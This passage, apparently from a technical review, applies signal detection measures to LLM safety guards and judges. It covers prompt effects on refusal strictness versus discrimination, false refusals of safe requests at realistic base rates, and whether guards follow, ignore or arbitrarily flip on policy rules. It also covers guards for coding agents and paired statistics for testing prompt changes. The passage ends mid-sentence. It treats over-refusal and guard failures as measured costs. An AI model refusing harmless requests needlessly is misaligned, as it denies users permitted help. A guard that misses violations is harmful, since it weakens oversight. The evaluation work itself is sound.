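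For a guard, an unsafe item is the signal, and the evidence is how strongly the model leans towards "unsafe". The ranges of evidence for safe and unsafe items overlap, because a harmless question about killing a frozen computer program can look more dangerous than a polite request that would help a fraudster. Wherever the cut-off is, some unsafe items usually fall below it and some safe ones above it.

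If H is the detection rate and FA the false-alarm rate, discriminability and the criterion are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

Here z(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard bell curve to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. This conversion stretches the percentage scale near its ends, so going from 98% to 99% changes z about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

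The theory treats the evidence from safe and unsafe items as two bell curves of equal width. Discriminability is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a guard that flags safe and unsafe items equally often. The criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. It is 0 when the guard misses unsafe items as often as it flags safe ones, and it falls as the guard gets stricter.

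Hu's averages give Llama a d' of about 0.4 and a c of −1.2, and OLMo a d' of about 1.2 and a c of 0.7. These figures are rough because each rate is an average over several test sets. OLMo is therefore better at telling harmful items from harmless ones, but much too lenient. If its cut-off were lowered until it caught 92% of harmful items, it would flag about 59% of harmless ones, well below the 85% that Llama flags at the same detection rate.

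Keeping d' fixed and varying c traces a curve on a graph with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Engineers call it the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the guard flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. At a d' of 0 it is a straight diagonal, and as d' grows it bows towards the top left. Its formula is

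H = Φ(z(FA) + d'),

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. The table gives four points on each of two curves.

| False-alarm rate | 1% | 4% | 6.7% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate if d' = 2.4 | 53% | 74% | 82% | 94% |
| Detection rate if d' = 3.2 | 81% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

If a guard's detection rate rises from 74% to 82% while its false alarm rate rises from 4% to 6.7%, the guard has become stricter by moving along the lower curve. Moving to the better curve would raise detection from 74% to 93% with false alarms still at 4%.

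Two guards can perform about equally at their default thresholds and still be on different curves. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested guards on 150 prompt-injection attacks and 150 harmless queries. At the default threshold, the chat model Gemma4-8B, reasoning step by step, caught 83% of the attacks. Clef-Flash-9B, a "decision model" that returns probabilities instead of text, did about as well, and neither model raised a false alarm. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, Gemma caught 87% and Clef-Flash at least 96%. Clef-Flash was on the better curve, but its default threshold was so lenient that it missed attacks it could have caught with very few false alarms. The size of the gap is uncertain because 1% of 150 harmless queries is only one or two.

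The assumption of equal widths may also be wrong for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. If safety judgements behave the same way, the calculated d' will change slightly even when only strictness does. With widths like those of Cacioli's two chat models, a rise in false alarms from 4% to 6.7% along a single curve would lower d' by about 0.1. A change in d' of that size is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has changed how well a model tells items apart.

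### Clearer system prompts made chat models stricter

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 chat models. Here H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, and FA is the share of safe requests it refuses.

The study used 72 system prompts in eight families, each with its own priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe alternatives, or treating supplied text as material to work on. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. One vague refusal prompt is "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." An explicit one tells the model to refuse requests for harmful, illegal or abusive actions and to give no operational details. A prompt with a fallback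 also covers awkward cases, for example by telling the model to still summarise or translate harmful text if that enables no harm, and to ask a question if the user's intent is unclear.

Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt, 600 of them unsafe and 250 safe. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth gave three frontier models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) only 28 to 30 requests each.

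All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts, where the decision criterion c averaged 0.302, than under the answering prompts, where it averaged 0.553. Discriminability changed less, averaging 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under the evidence prompts, and most other pairs of prompt families didn't differ significantly.

Gupta and Tanwisuth compare the two effects using partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what other factors explain. For prompt family, this share is .286 for the criterion and .080 for discriminability. These shares exaggerate the gap because they are based on squared differences. Switching from answering prompts to refusal prompts lowers c by 0.25, which raises both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25. A rise in d' from 2.25 to 2.46 moves each by only about 0.1, in opposite directions. By this measure, prompt family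 affects strictness two to three times as much as discriminability.

A gain of 0.2 in d' would still be worth having. At average strictness, it would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 76% to 79% and cut refusals of safe ones from 6.0% to 4.8%. But the choice of model matters far more than the choice of prompt. Average d' ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and model identity had a partial eta squared of .914.

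Greater clarity had an even more lopsided effect. The last two columns of the table below show the refusal rates of a hypothetical model with the average d' and c.

| Clarity of the prompt | Average d' | Average c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit with fallback | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80% | 5.8% |

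The differences in response bias (c) are statistically significant, but those in sensitivity (d') are not. The test for d' was fairly strong, so a weak test is unlikely to explain that result. The published averages and test statistic imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11 for the gain in d' from vague prompts to prompts with a fallback. The average benefit of this kind of clarity must therefore be small.

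The effect of wording on detection could still be large for some models. Changing the prompt family raised d' for some models and lowered it for others, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis has no term for such differences. An operator who uses one model could find a prompt that improves its detection, even if the same prompt has no effect on average across models.

The analysis also counts only outright refusals. If a model responds to a request for help with a weapon by asking what the user has in mind, that counts as a miss, even though the user has received nothing dangerous. Clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying responses from 32.3% to 47.4%, which may partly explain their relatively low d' of 2.28.

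An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned the labels based on the response alone. A human rater labelled 105 responses from the frontier models using the same six categories and agreed with the judge on 68.6%. That is low, but d' and c depend only on whether a response was labelled a refusal, and the published breakdown implies that only 10 to 14 of the 33 disagreements were about that.

The frontier models' scores are the least reliable numbers in the study. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered are unsafe, so one request can move a detection rate by 12.5 points. The main result holds for the ten open-weight models alone, where prompt family had a partial eta squared of .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability.

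Earlier work on chat models pointed the same way. For *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They then examined the internal activations of eight small chat models. The activations for harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't noticeably separate them further, but it moved both towards the region where the models refuse.

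A safety prompt can greatly change refusal rates. Without a prompt, Orca-2 complied with 54% of the harmful questions and refused none of the harmless ones. With a standard safety prompt, it complied with 2% and refused 4%. Greater strictness alone could explain this change, even though it looks like a large gain in discriminability. If d' had been the same in both conditions, Orca-2 would have refused fewer than one harmless question in 10,000 without the prompt. A test with 100 harmless questions is too small to distinguish that rate from 1%.

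### What extra strictness costs when unsafe requests are rare

The effect of a stricter prompt depends heavily on what share of requests is unsafe. Suppose a chat model with a d' of 2.4 receives 100,000 requests, 1% of them unsafe. Its operator replaces an answering prompt with a refusal prompt, and c falls from 0.553 to 0.302, as it did on average in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study.

| | c = 0.553 | c = 0.302 | Change |
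|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, of 1,000 | 741 (74%) | 815 (82%) | +74 |
| Safe requests refused, of 99,000 | 3,940 (4.0%) | 6,590 (6.7%) | +2,650 |
| Share of all refusals that are correct | 16% | 11% | −5 points |

The stricter prompt stops 74 more unsafe requests but turns away about 2,650 more harmless ones, or about 36 for each extra catch. On a test set that is half unsafe, the same change would look excellent, with almost three extra catches for every extra false refusal. Most safety benchmarks contain a far larger share of unsafe items than real traffic does, so they understate how many more harmless requests a stricter prompt turns away for each extra unsafe one it stops.

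Whether 36 false refusals are acceptable depends on the harm. They may be acceptable for help with a biological weapon, but probably not for mild profanity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes how people in perception experiments can similarly adjust their criterion to the rewards and penalties for hits and false alarms. An automatic optimiser that rewards only detection doesn't penalise false alarms, so it can score well just by lowering the criterion, c.

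A classifier on a better curve, with a d' of about 2.65 instead of 2.4, would catch the same 74 extra requests with no additional false refusals.

### Guards do improve when the prompt explains where the line is

The best evidence that a prompt can raise discriminability comes from guard models. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models, nearly all of them decision models, as guards on synthetic actions by coding agents. Each guard scored every action against a list of rules, such as those against permanently deleting data or reading passwords. One version of the prompt defined each rule in a single sentence, and the other added examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover.

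The examples raised the detection rate on all 23 models, by between 5.5 and 26.1 points, and lowered the false-alarm rate on 21 of them. The guard that Beno's company chose for its product, Jev 1.14, went from 89.3% to 98.2% detection while its false alarms fell from 2.49% to 0.83%. A change in strictness alone can't produce both improvements, because a stricter guard raises more false alarms.

Beno also edited the prompt without changing its meaning. Every rule originally included the same set of instructions, and Beno moved them so that they appeared only once. Converting the published rates into d' and c shows how differently the two edits worked. The table covers Jev and the three guards whose detection rates changed most when the shared instructions moved.

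| Guard | Definitions, instructions repeated | Definitions, instructions stated once | Examples added, instructions stated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify-1 | d' 1.95, c 0.36 | d' 1.90, c 0.65 | d' 2.48, c 0.72 |
| Clef Flash | d' 2.77, c 1.11 | d' 2.70, c 1.25 | d' 3.30, c 0.81 |
| Solar Decide Flash | d' 2.09, c 0.77 | d' 2.01, c 0.55 | d' 2.21, c 0.49 |
| Jev 1.14 | d' 3.14, c 0.32 | d' 3.20, c 0.36 | d' 4.49, c 0.15 |

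Moving the shared instructions lowered Classify-1's detection rate by 11.1 points, but almost all of that was a change in strictness, since its false alarms fell too. The other three guards in the table also kept nearly the same d'. Adding examples raised d' on all four, by 0.2 for Solar Decide Flash and by 1.3 for Jev. Some guards outside the table fit this pattern less well. Solar Decide's d', for instance, fell by about 0.26 when the instructions moved. Beno ran the two placements on different dates, and two guards' detection rates changed by 2.5 and 3.8 points between identical requests sent two weeks apart. Some of the apparent effect of placement may therefore be drift in the hosted models.

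Beno's examples worked where Gupta and Tanwisuth's clearer prompts didn't, probably because they contained different information. A one-sentence rule against permanent deletion leaves it unclear whether the rule covers moving a file to the trash, or a dry run that only lists what a command would delete, but a counterexample makes this clear. Gupta and Tanwisuth's explicit prompts include more detail about how to respond, but they don't specify which requests are "harmful, illegal, or abusive".

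Two of Beno's checks support this explanation. Replacing the names of commands and tools in the examples with general descriptions changed detection by at most half a point on the ten strongest models tested, so those models weren't just matching strings. Six weaker models lost between 2 and 10 points. Rewriting the examples as ordinary paragraphs also made little difference to three strong models, but Clef Flash, a weaker one, lost 6.4 points of detection.

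However, part of the gain comes from how the test was built. The language models that wrote the examples used the same rulebook as the model that checked the labels. Beno acknowledges that some of the "misses" under the short definitions may be reasonable, narrower readings of the rule. The guards may therefore have matched the rulebook author's meaning more closely without getting any better at recognising danger. This is still useful to an operator, because the purpose of a policy prompt is to convey what the operator means. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with an advertising policy, the largest gains similarly came from rules the company had already decided on.

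Beno's actions are synthetic, language models produced the labels, and the company behind the study sells this kind of guard. But the examples also worked on 16 new scenarios written after the first results, where detection rose for 22 of 23 models and false alarms fell for 21.

When a guard checks many rules, a false-alarm rate that looks negligible for each rule can still cause frequent interruptions for users. With definitions alone, Jev's false-alarm rate was 2.49% per rule, but at least one of the 23 rules wrongly fired on 30.6% of harmless actions. With examples, that share fell to 4.8%.

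More detail can also make a guard less strict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models that read both text and images a moderation policy at several levels of detail and had them judge posts from the social network Bluesky. With only short label descriptions, the models flagged too many posts. Detailed rules made every model flag fewer randomly chosen posts, which brought the flagging rate closer to that of human annotators. This shows that Gupta and Tanwisuth's result for refusals doesn't apply to all detailed prompts. It doesn't prove that the models got better at telling which posts break the rules, because a guard can flag the right number of posts and still pick the wrong ones.

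### How to test a change of prompt

To measure a new prompt's effect, an operator needs to run the old and new versions on the same items, both safe and unsafe, with labels that don't depend on either prompt. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate then give d' and c. If the guard outputs a score, the operator can also set the thresholds so that both versions have the same false-alarm rate, then compare their detection rates directly.

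A test needs several wordings of each version, because a lucky paraphrase can look like a better policy. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) is a good model for the design, although it is about language models that check mathematical reasoning, not safety. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether a model reports fewer errors after it has checked and repaired another solution. They used fixed sets of correct and incorrect solutions, three models and five wordings of the instructions. The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and no combination showed a reliable change in d'. Some of the smaller effects appeared under one wording but not others, including some that were significant under the wording chosen in advance.

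Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study also shows why finding no gain in d' is hard to interpret. If the safe and unsafe items are separate samples, the standard error of d' is twice that of c, because the formula for c includes a factor of one half. A study can therefore easily detect a change in strictness but miss a real change in discriminability. So they conclude only that any gain was too small for their design to detect.

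Adding paraphrases of the same items provides less information than adding new items. If an operator tests 25 items with five paraphrases each, the 125 verdicts aren't independent, because an item that is hard in one wording is usually hard in the others. If verdicts on the same item have a correlation of 0.8, the 125 verdicts contain about as much information as 30 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related verdicts when it estimates uncertainty, and the same method works for d' and c.

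Results by category matter because a new prompt can improve one category and damage another while the total stays the same. But categories are often small. Suppose that a category has 25 unsafe items, and that the guard caught 15 of them under the old prompt and 20 under the new one. Detection has risen from 60% to 80%. The usual 95% margin of error for the new rate is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) ≈ 0.16,

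or about 16 points in either direction.

This margin ignores the fact that both prompts judged the same items. A paired test uses that fact by looking only at the verdicts that changed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two classifiers in this way. Suppose that the new prompt caught six items that the old one missed and missed one that the old one caught. The other 18 verdicts stayed the same, so they don't favour either prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of the seven changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 is

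p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125.

That is well above the usual limit of 0.05, despite a gain of 20 points. A less conservative version of the test, called mid-p, gives 0.07. With one change in the wrong direction, the exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least eight changes are in the right direction.

How many items would be enough? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two prompts. If f is the share of verdicts that change and g is the net gain, an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level requires about

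N = 7.85 × (f − g²) / g².

In the example, f is 0.28 and g is 0.20, so the operator would need about 47 unsafe items in the category. A gain of 5 points with 10% of verdicts changing would require about 306. Without pairing, the operator would usually need more items. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

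When an operator tests many categories, some will seem to change by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that six independent tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. With 15 categories, the chance is 54%. The operator can choose the few categories that matter before running the test, or apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one.

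Safe items need the largest samples, because false alarms are rare and a small increase affects many users. Suppose a new prompt raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%, with 1.2% of safe items newly flagged and 0.2% no longer flagged. Detecting this increase takes about 1,090 safe items. Safe items are usually easier to collect than unsafe ones, because most ordinary traffic is safe.

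## Does a classifier follow the policy it is given?

A better policy prompt helps only if the classifier applies it. Rewording a policy can change an LLM judge's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. An operator can also change the policy's meaning and find that most of the verdicts that should change don't. One model can have both faults, since in both cases something other than the policy's meaning determines the verdict.

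### Thirteen judges and five policies

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 LLM judges. Ten were general chat models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were guard models: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

The main test set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators labeled each request with the kind of harm it mentioned, if any, and with low or high severity. Neutral information, such as statistics on suicide, counted as low severity. Because topic and severity were separate labels, Alloula and colleagues could change the policy and work out the new correct verdict for every request. They used five conditions.

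| Policy in the prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | No definition |
| Original | High-severity misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate |
| Variant A | As in the original, but all self-harm content is safe and all sexual content is unsafe |
| Variant B | Any mention of the five topics, even neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

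Under Variant B, even asking where to find resources on self-harm is unsafe.

Steerability is how far verdicts change when the meaning of the policy changes, compared with how far they should. For a judge f, N requests x and two policies s and s′, Alloula and colleagues calculate

steerability = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)].

The formula gives the share of verdicts that change, because each term in the sum is 1 if the judge's two verdicts on a request differ and 0 if they match. This share is then compared with the share of correct labels that the new policy changes.

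On the main test set, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts under Variants A and B, when more than 15% should have changed. Accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the policy changed accuracy by only about 2 points, so the original policy added little to what the judges had already learned in training.

Results with the ball-sports policy show that most judges could follow instructions. Alloula and colleagues generated 240 texts, of which 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. These judges labelled more than 95% of the texts correctly, though Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The team then applied the same policy to the main test set, where every request should count as safe because none mentions sport. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, mislabelled between 15% and 45% of the requests.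 About 40% of those requests are unsafe under the original policy, so the worst of these judges made roughly as many errors as if it had ignored the sports policy. An operator might welcome this behaviour in a guard model, which would keep flagging child abuse even if someone left it out of the policy, but it is an error in a judge that is supposed to measure compliance with a given policy.

Some judges were more steerable than others, and each judge's steerability was fairly consistent. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability didn't correlate reliably with accuracy, so an operator can't use the usual accuracy leaderboards to find a steerable judge.

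The judges were better at using new facts than following new rules. For 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

### Replacing "unsafe" with a number

Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "unsafe" from the task and asked the judges to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, using the same five topics and the same boundaries. Steerability more than doubled under the two variants.

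Their explanation is that the judge first works out what a request is about and how severe it is, then maps that onto a verdict. Safety training ties severe content tightly to the word "unsafe" but not to "1", so a policy that changes what counts as unsafe has little effect when the verdict label is "unsafe".

The steerability formula ignores which verdicts change, so more changes aren't always better. Suppose a new policy changes the correct label of 150 requests out of 1,000. A judge that made no errors under the old policy instead changes its verdicts on 150 other requests. Its steerability looks perfect, but it is wrong on 300 requests, twice as many as if it had ignored the new policy.

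The accuracy figures are therefore a useful check. The table gives balanced accuracy on the main test set. This is the average of the accuracy on safe items and the accuracy on unsafe items, so guessing scores 50%.

| Policy and material | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels "1" and "2" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, requests only | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Variant A, requests only | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Variant B, requests only | 54.1% | 55.9% |
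| Variant A, requests with responses | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Variant B, requests with responses | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Across the study's three test sets, the version with numbered classes scored higher in eight of ten comparisons under the variants. Numbering removed the whole loss under Variant A when the judges saw only requests. But under Variant B, when they also saw responses, the judges with numbered classes did no better than chance.

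The two prompts differ in layout as well as labels. The safety prompt defines low and high severity for each topic and separately defines high severity as unsafe, so the judge has to combine two statements. The numbered prompt directly defines which content belongs in which class. This simpler layout may explain some of the gain. Alloula and colleagues found that three rewordings of the safety prompt barely changed most judges' accuracy, but those rewordings changed the style and kept the definitions.

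LLM judges responded much more strongly when Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. The lenient policy kept the same risk categories but weakened the wording, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". Across five judges, 516 verdicts changed, and 515 went from unsafe to safe, as the new policy required.

A shift in the expected direction doesn't prove that the right verdicts changed. In Weng and colleagues' main sample from the same benchmark, human annotators' strict and lenient labels differed for half the records. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, DeepSeek probably changed too many verdicts (70.5%) and Claude Haiku too few (32%). Still, these judges clearly responded to the policy. A likely reason is that a lenient policy only requires a judge to let doubtful cases pass, whereas Variant A reverses the verdict on whole topics. Neither team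 tested both kinds of change on the same judges.

### Removing and reordering the rules

*LPG* reports a sharper test, on guard models. Each test case pairs a conversation with a list of rules, at least one of which the conversation violates. The researchers deleted the violated rule and kept the others, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, the guard trained to take an operator's own rules, switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small chat model used as a guard, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

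Qwen3-4B's 64% is less impressive than it looks because it probably describes only a few dozen flagged violations. The model's published accuracy and F1 imply that it caught only about one violation in five with the full list of rules. Some of those changed verdicts may also be noise, because the experiment had no control in which the researchers deleted an unrelated rule. DynaGuard's low figure is harder to dismiss, since noise would only have raised it.

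When the researchers deleted the entire list of rules, DynaGuard's F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6 because it called almost everything safe, so it wasn't simply applying a memorised list of violations. Perhaps it read a related rule broadly enough to cover the conversation, or had learned to treat any list of rules as a sign that something was wrong. Either way, a guard's verdicts can depend heavily on whether it has a policy, even if they don't depend on whether that policy includes the relevant rule.

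The second probe in *LPG* kept every rule and changed only the order.

| Model used as a guard | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Examples with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the rules were shuffled. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4, so the original order had been hurting it. The accuracy losses are the real evidence that verdicts flip arbitrarily. *LPG* also cites the standard deviations of the consistency scores, which range from 31 to 47 points, but these add nothing because any yes-or-no measure with the same averages has the same standard deviations. An operator can easily run the same check by shuffling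 its own rules.

### When does removing the policy matter?

Alloula and colleagues found that judges did about as well without a policy as with one, while the guards in *LPG* were 12 to 20 points less accurate without one. This is probably because the first study used familiar harms and the second used custom rules. A model already associates hate speech with "unsafe", but a discount is a violation only if a rule forbids it.

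Alloula and colleagues' sports texts support this. The judges hardly needed a policy for familiar harms, but they couldn't classify these texts without the ball-sports rule. They scored 58% with the ordinary harm policy in the prompt, which is the score for calling every text safe. Most of them scored above 95% with the ball-sports rule.

*AdaGuard* provides a second check by testing the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which keeps to a fixed list of harms. On the 543 cases of DynaBench, the collection of custom rules released with DynaGuard, it caught 6 of the 267 violations (2.25%). Knowledge of familiar harms therefore helps very little with these rules. The same model caught 26% of violations on AdaGuard's own test set of agent records, whose rules overlap more with ordinary safety concerns.

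The explanation probably accounts for most of the conflict between the two studies, although they also used different models and material. It implies that a policy has the most effect where training did not give the model a strong tendency. A policy that agrees with training adds little, and when a policy contradicts training, the model often follows its training instead, so the company that trained it keeps some of the control.

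Standard benchmarks are a poor test of whether a guard follows its policy, because a guard that ignores the prompt can still score well if the policy describes harms it was already trained to detect. Custom rules are a better test, and it is better still to delete one of those rules and check whether the guard's verdicts change.

### Several policies at once

A guard often has to apply several policies to the same text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured how often a model judged a text correctly under every policy. The larger guard did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger chat model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The chat model that OpenAI trained to make the larger guard scored 32.5%, so the training helped.

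These scores are lower than a guard's accuracy on a single policy, because a text counts as correct only if the guard's answer matches the reference label under every policy. If a guard has the same accuracy p on each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability pᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't state how many it used.

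Chat models in early 2025 were very bad at following long lists of rules. When Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game, the pass rates of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the list grew. Those models are now old, and they had to write a reply as well as obey the rules. A guard that only labels text may do better. *AdaGuard*'s largest model correctly classified 88.4% of cases with 51 to 100 rules, close to its overall accuracy of 89.5%.

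### Guards that cite the rule

One way to tie a verdict to the policy is to make the guard name the rule it found violated. The LPG guard first analyses the user's intent, then picks out the relevant rules, and finally gives a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". To save time, it compresses the first two steps into ten internal vectors instead of writing them out. A check takes about 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning.

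*LPG* reports that its guard scored 96.9% accuracy on GuardSet-X, the benchmark used for the reordering test, compared with 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B. But the LPG guard had trained on other examples from GuardSet-X. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, it scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. The method seems to have helped little there, even though that test is the closest to the fault LPG was designed to correct. *LPG* also doesn't report how often the cited rule is the right one.

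*AdaGuard* does measure this. Its test set has 500 agent records that violate a policy and 500 that don't. Readers can calculate from its published totals how often each guard named exactly the right rules.

| Guard | Violating records flagged | Flagged with exactly the right rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, a chat model used as a guard | 469 of 500 | 235 |
| AdaGuard-8B | 411 of 500 | 287 |

GPT-5.2 caught more violations, but it named the wrong set of rules in half of them. A detection rate can evidently include many verdicts that are right for the wrong reason, though this standard is strict, since one missing or extra rule makes the whole set wrong. AdaGuard-8B also had an advantage because its training data was built in the same way as the test. The order reversed on DynaBench, where GPT-5.2 gave the complete correct answer in 82.9% of cases, including those with no violation, and AdaGuard-8B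 did so in 70.7%.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate between language models to judge whether a response is safe. The system retrieves the passages of a policy document that most resemble the response. One model argues from these passages that the response is harmful, and another defends it. After two rounds, a third model gives the response two scores from 1 to 3, one for breach of policy and one for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", 4 means "borderline" and anything lower means "safe".

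This scoring rule limits how closely CourtGuard can follow a policy. A blatant breach of a rule against discounts would get 3 for the breach and 1 for the danger. The total of 4 is only borderline, even if the policy clearly forbids discounts.

CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy when judging responses on eight benchmarks, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. But several copies of CourtGuard's underlying model, voting without any policy text, reached 86%. The small gain from the policy is unsurprising, because the benchmarks mostly cover familiar harms.

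Suleymanov and colleagues also replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and four more than the base model. In another test, a legal expert agreed with its conclusions in 31 of 33 privacy and copyright cases. The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely. The researchers did not delete or reverse a rule in either test, so it is unclear how far the cited passages determined the verdicts.

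A guard's written explanation also may not show whether it applied the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a guard that writes a rationale before its verdict, as an audit trail, because a label alone doesn't show this. However, the rationales in its training data come from a teacher model that is given the correct verdict in advance, as is the teacher for LPG. A filter then removes ConsisGuard rationales that fail to justify the verdict or have little connection to the policy. A guard trained on such rationales learns what a good justification looks like, but may still reach its verdict by other means. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

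### Training on opposite verdicts

Another approach is to train a guard on cases where only the policy changes. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a guard will adapt to it. Its training data includes edited policies, for example with a narrower rule or an added exemption, and the correct label for each edit, so the same text can be labeled unsafe in one example and safe in another.

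*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well image guards follow the policy in their prompt. Its benchmark has 265 images, each with seven or eight policy prompts on average. A medical policy might allow nudity that a family policy forbids. Some pairs of prompts require opposite verdicts on the same image, and the main score is the percentage of these pairs for which the guard gets both verdicts right. A guard that never changes its verdict on an image scores 0, and one that tosses a coin for each verdict scores about 25.

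| Model used as an image guard | Average accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 almost always gave the same verdict under both policies. Humans agreed with the benchmark's labels 89% of the time, so a person whose errors were independent would judge both sides of a pair correctly about 79% of the time. PolicyShiftGuard's score is not far below that.

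To train it, Song and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that blocks the image and one with a policy that permits it. In addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers, they used

loss = max(0, m − [u(block) − u(permit)]),

where u is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is a required margin. The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy gives the image a score at least m higher than the permitting policy does. Without this term, the guard's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, although it trained on the same pairs. Accuracy still dropped from 86.3% on the kinds of policy seen in training to 69.9% on new ones, so the guard had only partly learned to read policies in general.

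Written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the paired score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general model without this training, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. A version of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason in text had an average F1 12.3 points lower (64.6) than the version that answered immediately.

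## How are these prompts optimised automatically, and what does that change?

Training a guard on opposite verdicts requires access to its weights. An operator that rents a model over the internet can usually change only the prompt, and it can use a program to rewrite it.

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for the prompt text that scores best on a chosen measure. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, define the task for systems with many prompts. For a guard with a single prompt, their definition reduces to

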